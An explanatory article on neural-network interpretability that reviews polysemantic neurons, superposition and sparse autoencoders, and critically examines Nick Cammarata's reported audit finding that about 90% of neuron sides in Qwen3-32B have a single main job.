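# Nick Cammarata's October 2026 audit of neuron sides in Qwen3-32B

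## Neurons and why researchers stopped reading them one by one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Researchers studying language models started with the obvious parts, the neurons, which are small computing units. A large model has hundreds of thousands of them or more. By about 2023 most researchers had moved on, because too many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

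In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on reading individual neurons too soon. His evidence included a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which about nine in ten neuron sides (a neuron's positive outputs, or its negative ones) appeared to have one main job. That figure is surprising only in light of the history that led researchers to give up on neurons.

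### What a neuron does

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through every layer. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. A typical layer does this twice, first with an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

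*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, defines a neuron as a hidden unit in the middle of the MLP whose output on a given token is a single number, its activation. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, using weights learned in training, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation is far from zero. In many current models, the activation can be negative as well as positive.

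A neuron's output is simpler. Each neuron has one fixed output vector, a list of numbers as long as the residual stream, and the MLP multiplies that vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Suppose the residual stream has four entries and a neuron's output vector is (0.5, 0, −1, 0). On a token where the activation is 2, the neuron adds (1, 0, −2, 0). Where the activation is 0.1, it adds (0.05, 0, −0.1, 0), and where the activation is −1, it adds (−0.5, 0, 1, 0). The size and sign of what the neuron adds vary from token to token, but it always lies along the same line.

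So understanding a neuron means finding out which tokens make it fire and what its firing contributes to the rest of the computation.

Any weighted combination of neurons can be computed and studied, so there must be some reason to single out individual neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the usual one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which can encourage meaningful quantities to line up with individual neurons. A plain vector space, such as a set of word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words), lacks this property. One can apply any invertible linear transformation to all the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate is different. The individual coordinates of such a space therefore have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues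 say that an MLP's neurons form a privileged basis, which makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron is interpretable but doesn't guarantee that it is.

### Polysemantic neurons

The best-known statement of the programme of reading neurons one at a time is *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that detect curves at particular angles and others that detect dog heads. They could trace through the weights how the network builds later detectors from earlier ones. They offered seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors, including an imitation they built by setting its weights by hand.

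In the same essay, Olah and colleagues reported the main obstacle, which was that some neurons responded to several unrelated inputs. One famous neuron fired for both cats and the fronts of cars. The group called such neurons polysemantic. They also made it harder to read the connections between neurons, which was part of the group's aim. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, Olah and colleagues pointed out, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

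Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In ratings that two groups published in 2023, people and automated methods could make sense of only a small share of neurons.

A neuron is called polysemantic when someone looks at the inputs that make it fire and can't see what they have in common, so the label depends partly on how they look. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap discuss a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the writer of the fourth Gospel. Judging by the inputs, these are unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in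 both cases the neuron adds the token "John".

### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis, which was proposed to explain polysemantic neurons, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. "Feature" has no settled definition, but it is roughly a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as a curve in an image or a reference to a particular person. Elhage and colleagues assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that the feature's strength on a given input is how far the activations extend along that direction. Under the hypothesis, the network fits in more features than neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

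A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. But features then interfere with each other, because a feature that is present also registers faintly as other features whose directions are not quite perpendicular to its own.

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A lies at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). These points form an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues give as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features. The network stores an input by adding up the arrows of the features present. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the resulting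 point lies along that feature's arrow, then setting any negative reading to zero (an operation called ReLU).

| Features present | Stored point | Raw readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the reading is perfect, even though three features share two dimensions. When two are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. Whether sharing dimensions is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is present on about 13.5% of inputs and two or more on only about 0.7%.

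This is why the hypothesis depends so heavily on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with two dimensions on made-up data with five features. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored more than two. The step that removes negative readings also matters, because they show that storing more features than there are dimensions never improves a purely linear network. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks.

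If the two coordinates of the plane are two neurons, the first takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The second is 0 for A, positive for B and negative for C. Neither neuron stands for one feature, so someone reading them one at a time would call both polysemantic. Superposition among neurons has to produce neurons like these, because there are fewer neurons than features.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, and much of the argument over the 2026 audit depends on this. A network could store two features in two neurons along perpendicular diagonals. Both neurons would then respond to both features, but two neurons have room for two features, and a simple rotation would separate them. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single neuron can only be on or off and four features never occur together, each followed by a different token.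 If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will favour the second arrangement, so the neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had also found that neurons still responded to several features when they forced models to use so few neurons at a time that superposition was impossible.

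Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons but is a vector space that could hold more features than it has dimensions.

The word "superposition" goes back to *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues used it for a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a clean car detector over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now thinks the group misread it.

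### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis holds, reading neurons one by one is close to hopeless. A network would put two features in the same neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, and many other pairings would have worked almost as well, so knowing which features share a neuron would reveal almost nothing about how the network works. Cammarata compares the result to a knot that researchers have to undo before they can study anything.

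The tool that much of the field settled on for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, separate model. It takes the activations of all the neurons in a layer on some token, which form a vector x, and learns to rewrite that vector as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, each f is the strength of that direction on this token, and b is a constant offset. The list of directions is longer than the list of neurons, often many times longer. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x inaccurately and for using large or numerous strengths, so it learns to rebuild each token's x from a handful of the thousands of directions available. Without the second penalty the result would not be useful, because there are endless ways to write x as a sum of so many directions. In the triangle example, a successful autoencoder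 would take points scattered over a plane and return three arrows.

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations, and focused on a run with 4,096 features. They argued that the typical feature was much easier to interpret than the typical neuron. This was enough to set a direction for the field, but they had found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. They also took no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description after the fact. A researcher who uses this method studies an approximation of the network, which may leave out something important.

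Shone and Dunlap wrote in November 2026 that few current tools use neurons. Most use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in ordinary language. Besides polysemanticity, they list two observations that led researchers to move away from neurons: representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

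### Open weights, Cammarata and the essay

Auditing neurons requires access that ordinary chatbot users do not have. The auditor must run text through the model, record what each neuron outputs on each token, read the output vectors from the weights, and ideally switch neurons off to see what breaks. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published its weights, the numbers fixed in training, for anyone to download. Outsiders can therefore examine the same neurons, although repeating an audit exactly also requires the auditor's texts and criteria. Studying an open-weight model gives no direct evidence about the leading companies' closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's techniques work on those models, but thinks it reasonable to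 expect that some would.

Cammarata helped make the case against neurons. At OpenAI he worked out many of the circuits in InceptionV1, was the second author of *Zoom In*, and later started a project that used one language model to write explanations of another's neurons. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools and so benefits commercially if networks are readable. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*).

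Cammarata's central claim in the essay is that a network's own neurons and circuits are already the parts researchers can understand. Cammarata attributes most of what looked like arbitrary packing to neurons that started with one pattern and expanded to related ones, and concludes that researchers can study networks directly without untangling them first.

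## What the audit reported and which model it examined

The essay reports the result in one sentence and a long footnote. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron sides (called "poles" in the essay) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4% or so.

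These shares add up to between 99 and 101%, so apart from rounding they cover every side. There is no category for a side with two or more unrelated jobs, so any such side has to be among the last 2 to 4%, along with sides that may have a simple job nobody has spotted yet. If the auditors sorted the other sides correctly, at most about 4% of sides can be arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata calls the audits "preliminary" and writes "we estimate" when giving the shares. Because "audits" is plural, the figures might be a pooled count, an average, or a rough summary of several runs with different settings. The range of 2 to 4% might reflect differences between audits or cases that the auditors found hard to classify. Cammarata doesn't specify which.

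The essay gives two much lower figures from 2023 before its own. When Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their one-layer model scored on a rubric with a maximum of 14, the median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a detailed account of the essay by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, warns against comparing that 1.7% directly with the audit's 90%, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. The unit differs too, since the 2023 project scored whole neurons and the audit scored sides.

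### The footnote

According to Cammarata, the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, how deep in the network the neuron is, how dense the small circuits around it are, and what the auditor considers "one thing". For example, if one side of a neuron fires for closely related idioms in two languages, one auditor might record one job and another might record two.

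According to Cammarata, counting weaker activations mostly adds related uses and does less to make a neuron unintelligible. A stricter auditor would therefore mainly move sides from "one main job" (90%) to "two related jobs" (7%), so the combined 97% should be more stable than either figure alone.

According to the footnote, about 97% of sides in the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, looking at strong activations, were not arbitrary mixtures, though these were "relatively small samples". This agrees with the main estimate, in which 90% of sides have a single main job and 7% have two related jobs, since neither kind is an arbitrary mixture. It gives no reason to think that more than 90% have a single main job.

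Cammarata also warns that tools can make a neuron look messier than it is. One neuron responds to the Titanic, and a tool listed unrelated jobs for it as well. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text. Cammarata reports that supposedly unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be related on a closer look. If so, a purely automatic count would understate how orderly the neurons are. But auditors who recheck only the sides that a tool has flagged will catch the mistakes that make neurons look messy and miss any that make them look clean. Cammarata does not specify whether the 90% was calculated before or after such corrections.

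Cammarata thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter far more than the exact share. In the footnote, Cammarata explains that the number stayed in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without it, and that readers should treat it as "a broad pointer to the regime a neural network is in". That is sensible for an informal estimate, and arguments shouldn't depend on the difference between 90% and, say, 85%.

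### Qwen3-32B

Alibaba released Qwen3-32B on 29 April 2025, so it was almost 18 months old when the essay came out. It is a capable model but a long way from the best current ones. On its *Qwen3-32B* page, the research organisation Epoch AI ranks it 11th of the 113 models it was tracking when Qwen3-32B was released, and joint 142nd of 248 more recently.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3-32B as the largest of six dense models in the Qwen3 family. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole MLP in each layer. The family also includes two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many smaller MLPs. The team trained all of them on about 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages and dialects.

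The Qwen team calls the version trained only to predict text Qwen3-32B-Base. It uses the name Qwen3-32B for the version with further training, which can either answer quickly or write out its reasoning first. If Cammarata follows this convention, the audit examined the version with further training.

The number of neurons is the number of layers times the width of each layer's MLP, meaning the number of neurons in it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons the same way in six other models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 64 layers but not the MLP width. ApX, a website that lists models' specifications, gives a width of 25,600. So does a configuration file on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that has the same number of layers and attention heads as Qwen3-32B. But ApX's layer count differs from the technical report's, so its width figure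 needs checking.

The model's total size provides one. Each neuron in this design has three lists of 5,120 weights, two for reading from the residual stream and one for writing to it. With 25,600 neurons in each of 64 layers, that makes

64 × 25,600 × 3 × 5,120 ≈ 25.2 billion weights.

The attention blocks add about 6.0 billion weights, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add about 1.6 billion. The total is about 32.8 billion, which fits the "32B" in the name. Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier model, has 27,648 neurons per layer, and that width would bring Qwen3-32B to about 34.8 billion. So 25,600 neurons per layer looks right, and roughly three-quarters of the model's weights belong to its neurons.

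Qwen3-32B therefore has 64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 sides. If the estimated shares held for the whole model, the counts would be as follows.

| Category | Estimated share | Sides in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% | about 2,950,000 |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | about 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | about 2 to 4% | about 66,000 to 131,000 |

These numbers are extrapolations, not counts. Even a small percentage of sides that nobody understands comes to between 1,000 and 2,000 in an average layer. Suppose a researcher wants to follow a computation through 50 sides, and each has the same independent chance of being one that nobody understands. The chance that all 50 are understood is 36% if that rate is 2%, and 13% if it is 4%. The neurons in a real computation aren't a random sample, so the true odds could be better or worse.

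### How many sides, and which ones

Cammarata's statement of the result and its footnote do not give the number of sides examined, how the auditors chose them, or the verdicts on individual sides. DeepTech gives no sample size for the audits either, and says the statistics for large models such as Qwen and Kimi still need a fuller technical paper to support them. DeepTech describes a test on 200 randomly drawn neurons, but that test checked whether explanations could predict when a neuron would fire. It did not count jobs, and DeepTech does not link those 200 neurons to the 90%.

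The number of sides matters because the share with one main job in a small sample can differ from the true share by chance. If, hypothetically, the auditors had drawn 200 sides at random from the whole model and found that 180 (90%) had one main job, the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance could have moved the result, would run from about 85% to 93%. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger sample.

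| Sides drawn at random (hypothetical) | Sides with one main job | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79 to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85 to 93% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 89 to 91% |

The broad claim that most sides have one main job would hold anywhere within these intervals. The estimate for the smallest category, the sides that could not be explained, is less certain relative to its size. If 6 of the 200 sides (3%) fell into this category, the interval would run from about 1.4% to 6.4%, or 45,000 to 210,000 sides across the whole model. A sample of a few hundred cannot support a range as narrow as 2% to 4%, so either the auditors examined many more sides or the range does not account for sampling error.

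How the auditors chose the sides could matter more than how many they chose. The intervals assume that every side in the model was equally likely to be drawn, and Cammarata notes that the share varies with depth. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 95% of sides have one main job in 48 of the layers and 75% do in the other 16. The share for the whole model is then 90%, but sampling only the 48 layers would give about 95%, and sampling only the 16 would give about 75%, however many sides were examined. Favoring sides that fire often, or that are easy to describe with tools, could distort the result in the same way.

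The individual verdicts would let outsiders test a different part of the result by checking whether they would sort the same sides the same way. Without the verdicts, outsiders can run their own audit, but if it came out at 75%, they could not tell whether they had sampled different sides or used a stricter definition of one job.

### Figures from other models

Much of the press coverage gave a different number. The Chinese technology news site Leiphone published *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* the day after the essay, and the end of the headline translates as "AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons are clearly visible". The 99% refers to the last layer of a modern image model, not to Qwen3-32B, as stated further down in the article.

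Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, the image classifier from the early circuits work. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. DeepTech identifies the improved network as a ConvNeXt, a newer design with residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total as a transformer's layers do. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and calls them "broadly legible" at every scale. The 99 to 100% figure covers only one layer and is the share of neurons that are easy to interpret, while the audit's 90% is the share of sides with one main job.

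DeepTech's headline refers to the right model but changes the claim, saying that the functions of 90% of neurons can be explained. Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron sides have a single main job, and the auditors can explain more than that because they also understand the 7% of sides with two related jobs. The share of neurons with one main job on each side is between 80% and 90%. It is 80% if the other 10% of sides all belong to different neurons, since 20% of neurons would then have one such side, and 90% if those sides come in pairs. Even neurons with one main job on each side could have two different jobs in total.

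The model names also cause confusion. Tigges and colleagues' November paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from a later generation than Qwen3-32B. In the Qwen Team's naming scheme, "35B" means 35 billion parameters in total, and "A3B" means about 3 billion of them are active on each token. The paper can show whether a similar pattern appears in a related model, but its percentages can't be used to confirm or correct those for Qwen3-32B. Its main unit is also different, because Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's firings by their role in the computation.

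Cammarata writes that dense and mixture-of-experts models "seem roughly similar", and that results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If this holds, it would be an important extension, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the launch post on the Kimi website, about 85 times as many as Qwen3-32B. But the essay's summary gives no percentages for the comparison and leaves the details to the companion paper, whose abstract has figures only for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that the paper's measurements of how few neurons a model needs on each token also all come from that model. Without percentages for Kimi K3, readers cannot tell whether "similar" means 90% of sides, 80%, or a general impression from looking at some of its neurons.

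## What a neuron side is

Cammarata's percentages are shares of sides, not of neurons. A neuron's positive side is everything it does when its activation is above zero, and its negative side is everything it does when its activation is below zero. An auditor explaining one side ignores the outputs from the other. A neuron can't fire on both sides at once because its activation can't be both positive and negative.

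A neuron side is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata's term is "neuron pole", which inneratom-ai explain the same way. The word "side" comes from news coverage of his essay, such as *OpenAI前大牛认错！误判AI近十年，90%神经元只干一件事* (2026) from the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). The article reports that both sides of a neuron can carry information and that the team counted positive and negative responses separately.

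### Why modern neurons have two sides

Many older networks had neurons with only one side. Each neuron took one weighted sum of its inputs and passed it through ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron could add its output vector or do nothing, but never subtract the vector.

Qwen3-32B uses a newer design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, the "gate" and the "up" reading. Both are weighted sums of the stream's entries, each with its own learned weights. The neuron combines them like this:

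activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It returns large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. In between it dips a little below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The up reading doesn't pass through any such function, so it can be strongly negative, and then the activation can be too. There are four combinations of signs:

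| Gate | SiLU(gate) | Up | Activation | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | about +5.7 | positive |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | about −5.7 | negative |
| −1 | −0.27 | −4 | about +1.1 | positive |
| −1 | −0.27 | 4 | about −1.1 | negative |

The neuron has one output vector, so its negative side adds the same vector reversed. If the positive side directly raises the model's score for a possible next token, the negative side directly lowers it.

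In the last two rows, the up reading is twice as large as in the first two, but the activation is only about a fifth as strong. Since SiLU never falls below about −0.28, a neuron with a negative gate would need an up reading above 20 in magnitude to reach an activation of 5.7. Strong firings on both sides therefore come almost entirely from a positive, or "open", gate. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) found that suppressing large gate values made small, already trained SwiGLU models worse. But models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at high values did about as well as ordinary ones, so models don't have to depend on large gate values.

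Each side thus covers two different situations. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe an idealised neuron whose gate is positive when the next token should be a verb. Its up reading measures whether the residual stream leans towards or away from the word "review", and its output vector points towards "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens the existing leaning, adding "review" on its positive side and subtracting it on its negative side. When a verb is slightly unlikely, the gate is weakly negative and the effect reverses, so a stream leaning away from "review" gets a small push towards it.

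That small push belongs to the positive side, although it occurs in nearly the opposite context from strong positive firings. An auditor who includes weak activations will find both kinds of context on the positive side. Tigges and colleagues call activations "double-negative" when both readings are negative, and ran a separate ablation test on them.

Which side counts as positive is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the up weights and the output vector doesn't change what the neuron does. The activation changes sign and the vector reverses direction, so the two changes cancel. The texts on the neuron's positive and negative sides would swap. A network's random starting weights usually have no preferred sign, so there is no reason to expect positive sides to be tidier than negative ones overall. A researcher who looks only at positive activations sees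 only one arbitrarily labeled side of each neuron.

Some neurons make little use of one side. If a neuron's gate and up weights point in the same direction, the two readings always have the same sign and the activation is never negative. If they point in opposite directions, the activation is never positive. If they are at right angles, all four combinations of signs can occur. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of 12 language models, including two from the earlier Qwen2.5 family, and found many neurons whose gate and up weights are nearly at right angles. Other neurons favor one side, such as the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose gate is open only when its activation is negative, according to Shone and Dunlap.

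An auditor therefore needs a rule for sides that only fire faintly. If they were left out, the 90% would apply to fewer than the full 3.3 million sides. Counting them as "not yet understood" would mean they made up at most 2 to 4% of sides, since that is the size of the whole category. Cammarata gives no rule in the sentence that reports the result or in its footnote.

### The cat-and-car neuron

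Cammarata's best-known example of reading both sides is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image model. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

Olah and colleagues considered whether the things that made this neuron fire had something in common, and decided that they did not. They used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues wrote that the neuron responded to these and "not some subtle shared feature".

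Cammarata now thinks there is a shared feature that isn't very subtle. On this reading, the neuron's positive side responds to pointed V shapes. Leiphone lists fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats as examples. The negative side responds to round things, such as round faces, balls and wheels.

Leiphone describes two changes in method behind the new reading. First, Cammarata's team constrained the program that generates the visualisations to stay close to the way real images activate the network. A program that only maximises a neuron's activation can add textures that raise it but aren't what the neuron usually responds to. ImageNet, the photo collection used to train InceptionV1, has so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the visualisations. Second, the team looked for the images that suppress the neuron most, as well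 as those that excite it most. According to DeepTech, Cammarata also checked the neuron's connections to neurons before and after it.

The negative side helps to choose between explanations that fit the positive side equally well. Cat faces and car fronts excite the neuron, so it could be a neuron for cats and cars or a neuron for pointed shapes. But wheels, balls and round faces suppress it. Wheels are parts of cars, so they should excite a neuron for cars or at least have no effect on it, whereas a neuron for pointed shapes would be suppressed by all of these round things.

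This makes the new reading more plausible than the old one. But the new reading doesn't clearly explain the cat legs on the 2020 list, which aren't obviously V-shaped. It also relies on people judging what a set of pictures has in common, as the group's earlier conclusion did. Plain drawings of V shapes, without fur, flames or metal, would be a more direct test. Olah and colleagues used artificial images of this kind to test their curve detectors.

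The cat-and-car neuron also differs from the neurons in the audit because later neurons receive only its positive side, while later layers in Qwen3-32B receive both sides. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A round shape can cancel some of the excitation from a pointed one, but once the total is below zero, later neurons receive zero no matter how negative it is. The negative side can still help researchers understand what the neuron measures.

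### Santa Claus and capital cities

An experiment on a language model shows what researchers can miss by ignoring the negative side. According to 网易, the team gave the model a small mystery set on Christmas morning. The cookies had been eaten down to crumbs, the milk was gone, there was soot below the chimney, and a neighbour had heard sleigh bells in the night. When asked who was responsible, the model answered "Santa Claus" with near certainty.

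The team then switched off 20 neurons with labels such as "Christmas" or "Santa Claus". The model still gave "Santa Claus" a probability of 76%. When the team switched off eight other neurons instead, the probability fell to 6%.

Cammarata attributes the difference to the neurons' two sides. Someone who looked only at positive activations might label a neuron "capital cities", although its effect on the Santa Claus answer came from its negative side. The fall to 6% is unsurprising, since these were the neurons that mattered for this answer. The much smaller effect of switching off 20 neurons with apparently relevant labels is more useful. A single prompt doesn't show how often labels fail in this way, but this result is a good reason to label each side separately.

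This neuron also raises a problem with turning the audit's figure into a statement about neurons. If each side has one clear job, the audit would count two clean sides, but someone judging the neuron as a whole would probably call it polysemantic, because capital cities and Santa Claus have no obvious connection.

### What the figure implies for whole neurons

The end of 网易's headline translates as "90% of neurons do only one thing". This doesn't follow from the audit, even if every side was judged correctly.

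If a share p of sides have one main job, the share of neurons with one on each side lies between 2p − 1 and p. That gives the range of 80% to 90%, and where the true share falls depends on whether the other sides tend to occur in the same neurons:

| Where the other 10% of sides are | Neurons with one main job on each side | Number in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All in different neurons | 80% | about 1,311,000 |
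| Spread at random | 81% | about 1,327,000 |
| Always two to a neuron | 90% | about 1,475,000 |

The middle row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, the chance that both sides of a neuron have one main job if the sides are independent. They may not be independent, because they share a gate, and a neuron whose gate opens in a wide variety of contexts could easily be hard to explain on both sides. That would raise the share above 81%, but it would reach 90% only if every side without one main job shared a neuron with another such side.

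None of these rows gives the share of neurons with only one job in total, because the capital-cities neuron could be in any of them. That share could be as high as 90% given the audit's percentages, if the sides outside the main category always come in pairs from the same neuron and the two sides of every other neuron do one job together. It could also be close to zero, if nearly every neuron does one thing on its positive side and something unrelated on its negative side.

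If 90% of sides have one main job and 7% have two, the average is 0.90 + 2 × 0.07 = 1.04 main jobs per side, or 2.08 per neuron. This doesn't count offshoots or the sides that nobody understands yet.

A neuron's two sides may do one job or two, depending on how they are related. The two sides of the cat-and-car neuron form one contrast, between pointed and round. A single description also covers the "review" neuron's strong firings on both sides: when a verb is likely, strengthen the existing leaning towards or away from "review". Counting sides splits the one job of such a neuron in two. Another neuron has capital cities on one side and Santa Claus on the other, and counting sides makes this apparent mixture look like two tidy units. To tell these cases apart, an audit would have to report the share of neurons for which one short description covers both sides, which Cammarata's estimate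 doesn't include.

### Whether to count sides or neurons

The best argument for counting sides is that they behave like separate units. They fire on different tokens and push the output in opposite directions. It is even possible to write a neuron as two one-sided ones without changing the model. If v is the output vector, let p be the activation when it is positive and zero otherwise, and let n be the size of the activation when it is negative and zero otherwise. The neuron's contribution is then

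activation × v = p × v + n × (−v).

The first term is a unit that can only add v, and the second is a unit that can only add −v. At most one is active on any token. Each resembles a ReLU neuron, which can also push in only one direction.

Sides are a fairer unit than whole neurons for comparing Qwen3-32B with older networks. The 2023 OpenAI project studied GPT-2, whose neurons have no separate up reading and never output below about −0.17. Those neurons are nearly one-sided, so scoring a whole neuron in GPT-2 is more like scoring one side in Qwen3-32B than scoring a whole neuron there, though the two studies differ in other ways.

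Both sides also seem to matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Explaining only the positive extreme would leave out one of these two ranges.

Researchers can also manipulate the two directions separately. The *Neuron Persona Library* is an online collection of replies from Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the audited model. For each of the model's 442,368 neurons, the library's creators asked the model "Who are you?" with the neuron pushed up and again with it pushed down. They pushed a neuron up by adding its output vector to the residual stream, and down by subtracting it. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, the model replied that it was a smallpox virus. About 4% of the final replies (34,220 of 884,736) described the model as someone or something other than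 an AI.

These pushes started at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, and the researchers reduced them only if the reply was incoherent. One neuron probably contributes far less than this in normal use. The pushes also bypass the gate and up readings, so the replies provide no evidence about which texts make each side fire or whether that side has one job.

The audit lists other limits. It used only one prompt, and a neuron might act differently on others. Claude Haiku 5.5, another language model, sorted the replies, and no human checked its labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the researchers changed only which prompts were processed together. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in reruns with three such groupings. The collection is good evidence that pushing a neuron's output in either direction can produce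 separate results, but it can't support the 90% figure.

The main argument against counting sides is that it makes the test easier. Each label has to cover only half of a neuron's range, so a neuron with two unrelated functions can pass twice. Splitting the range further would make almost anything look clean. An auditor could cut a neuron's activations into ten bands and label each separately, and many of the bands would contain fewer kinds of text than the whole neuron.

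Cutting at zero is easier to defend than cutting anywhere else, because the neuron's effect reverses there. Going from an activation of 4 to 5 only adds slightly more of the same vector. The objection still has force, though, because the two sides always have exactly opposite output vectors, which makes them less independent than two separate neurons.

If a later neuron's up reading rises when the capital-cities neuron fires on its positive side, the same reading must fall when that neuron fires on its negative side, in texts about Santa Claus. This may be harmless if the later neuron's gate is closed in those texts, but the network can't adjust one connection without adjusting the other. A researcher tracing the computation has to keep both labels in mind. Between two such neurons, one weight represents four connections from side to side. That is far fewer than the 25 connections Olah and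 colleagues worried about between neurons with five meanings each, but more than the single connection that "one neuron, one job" suggests.

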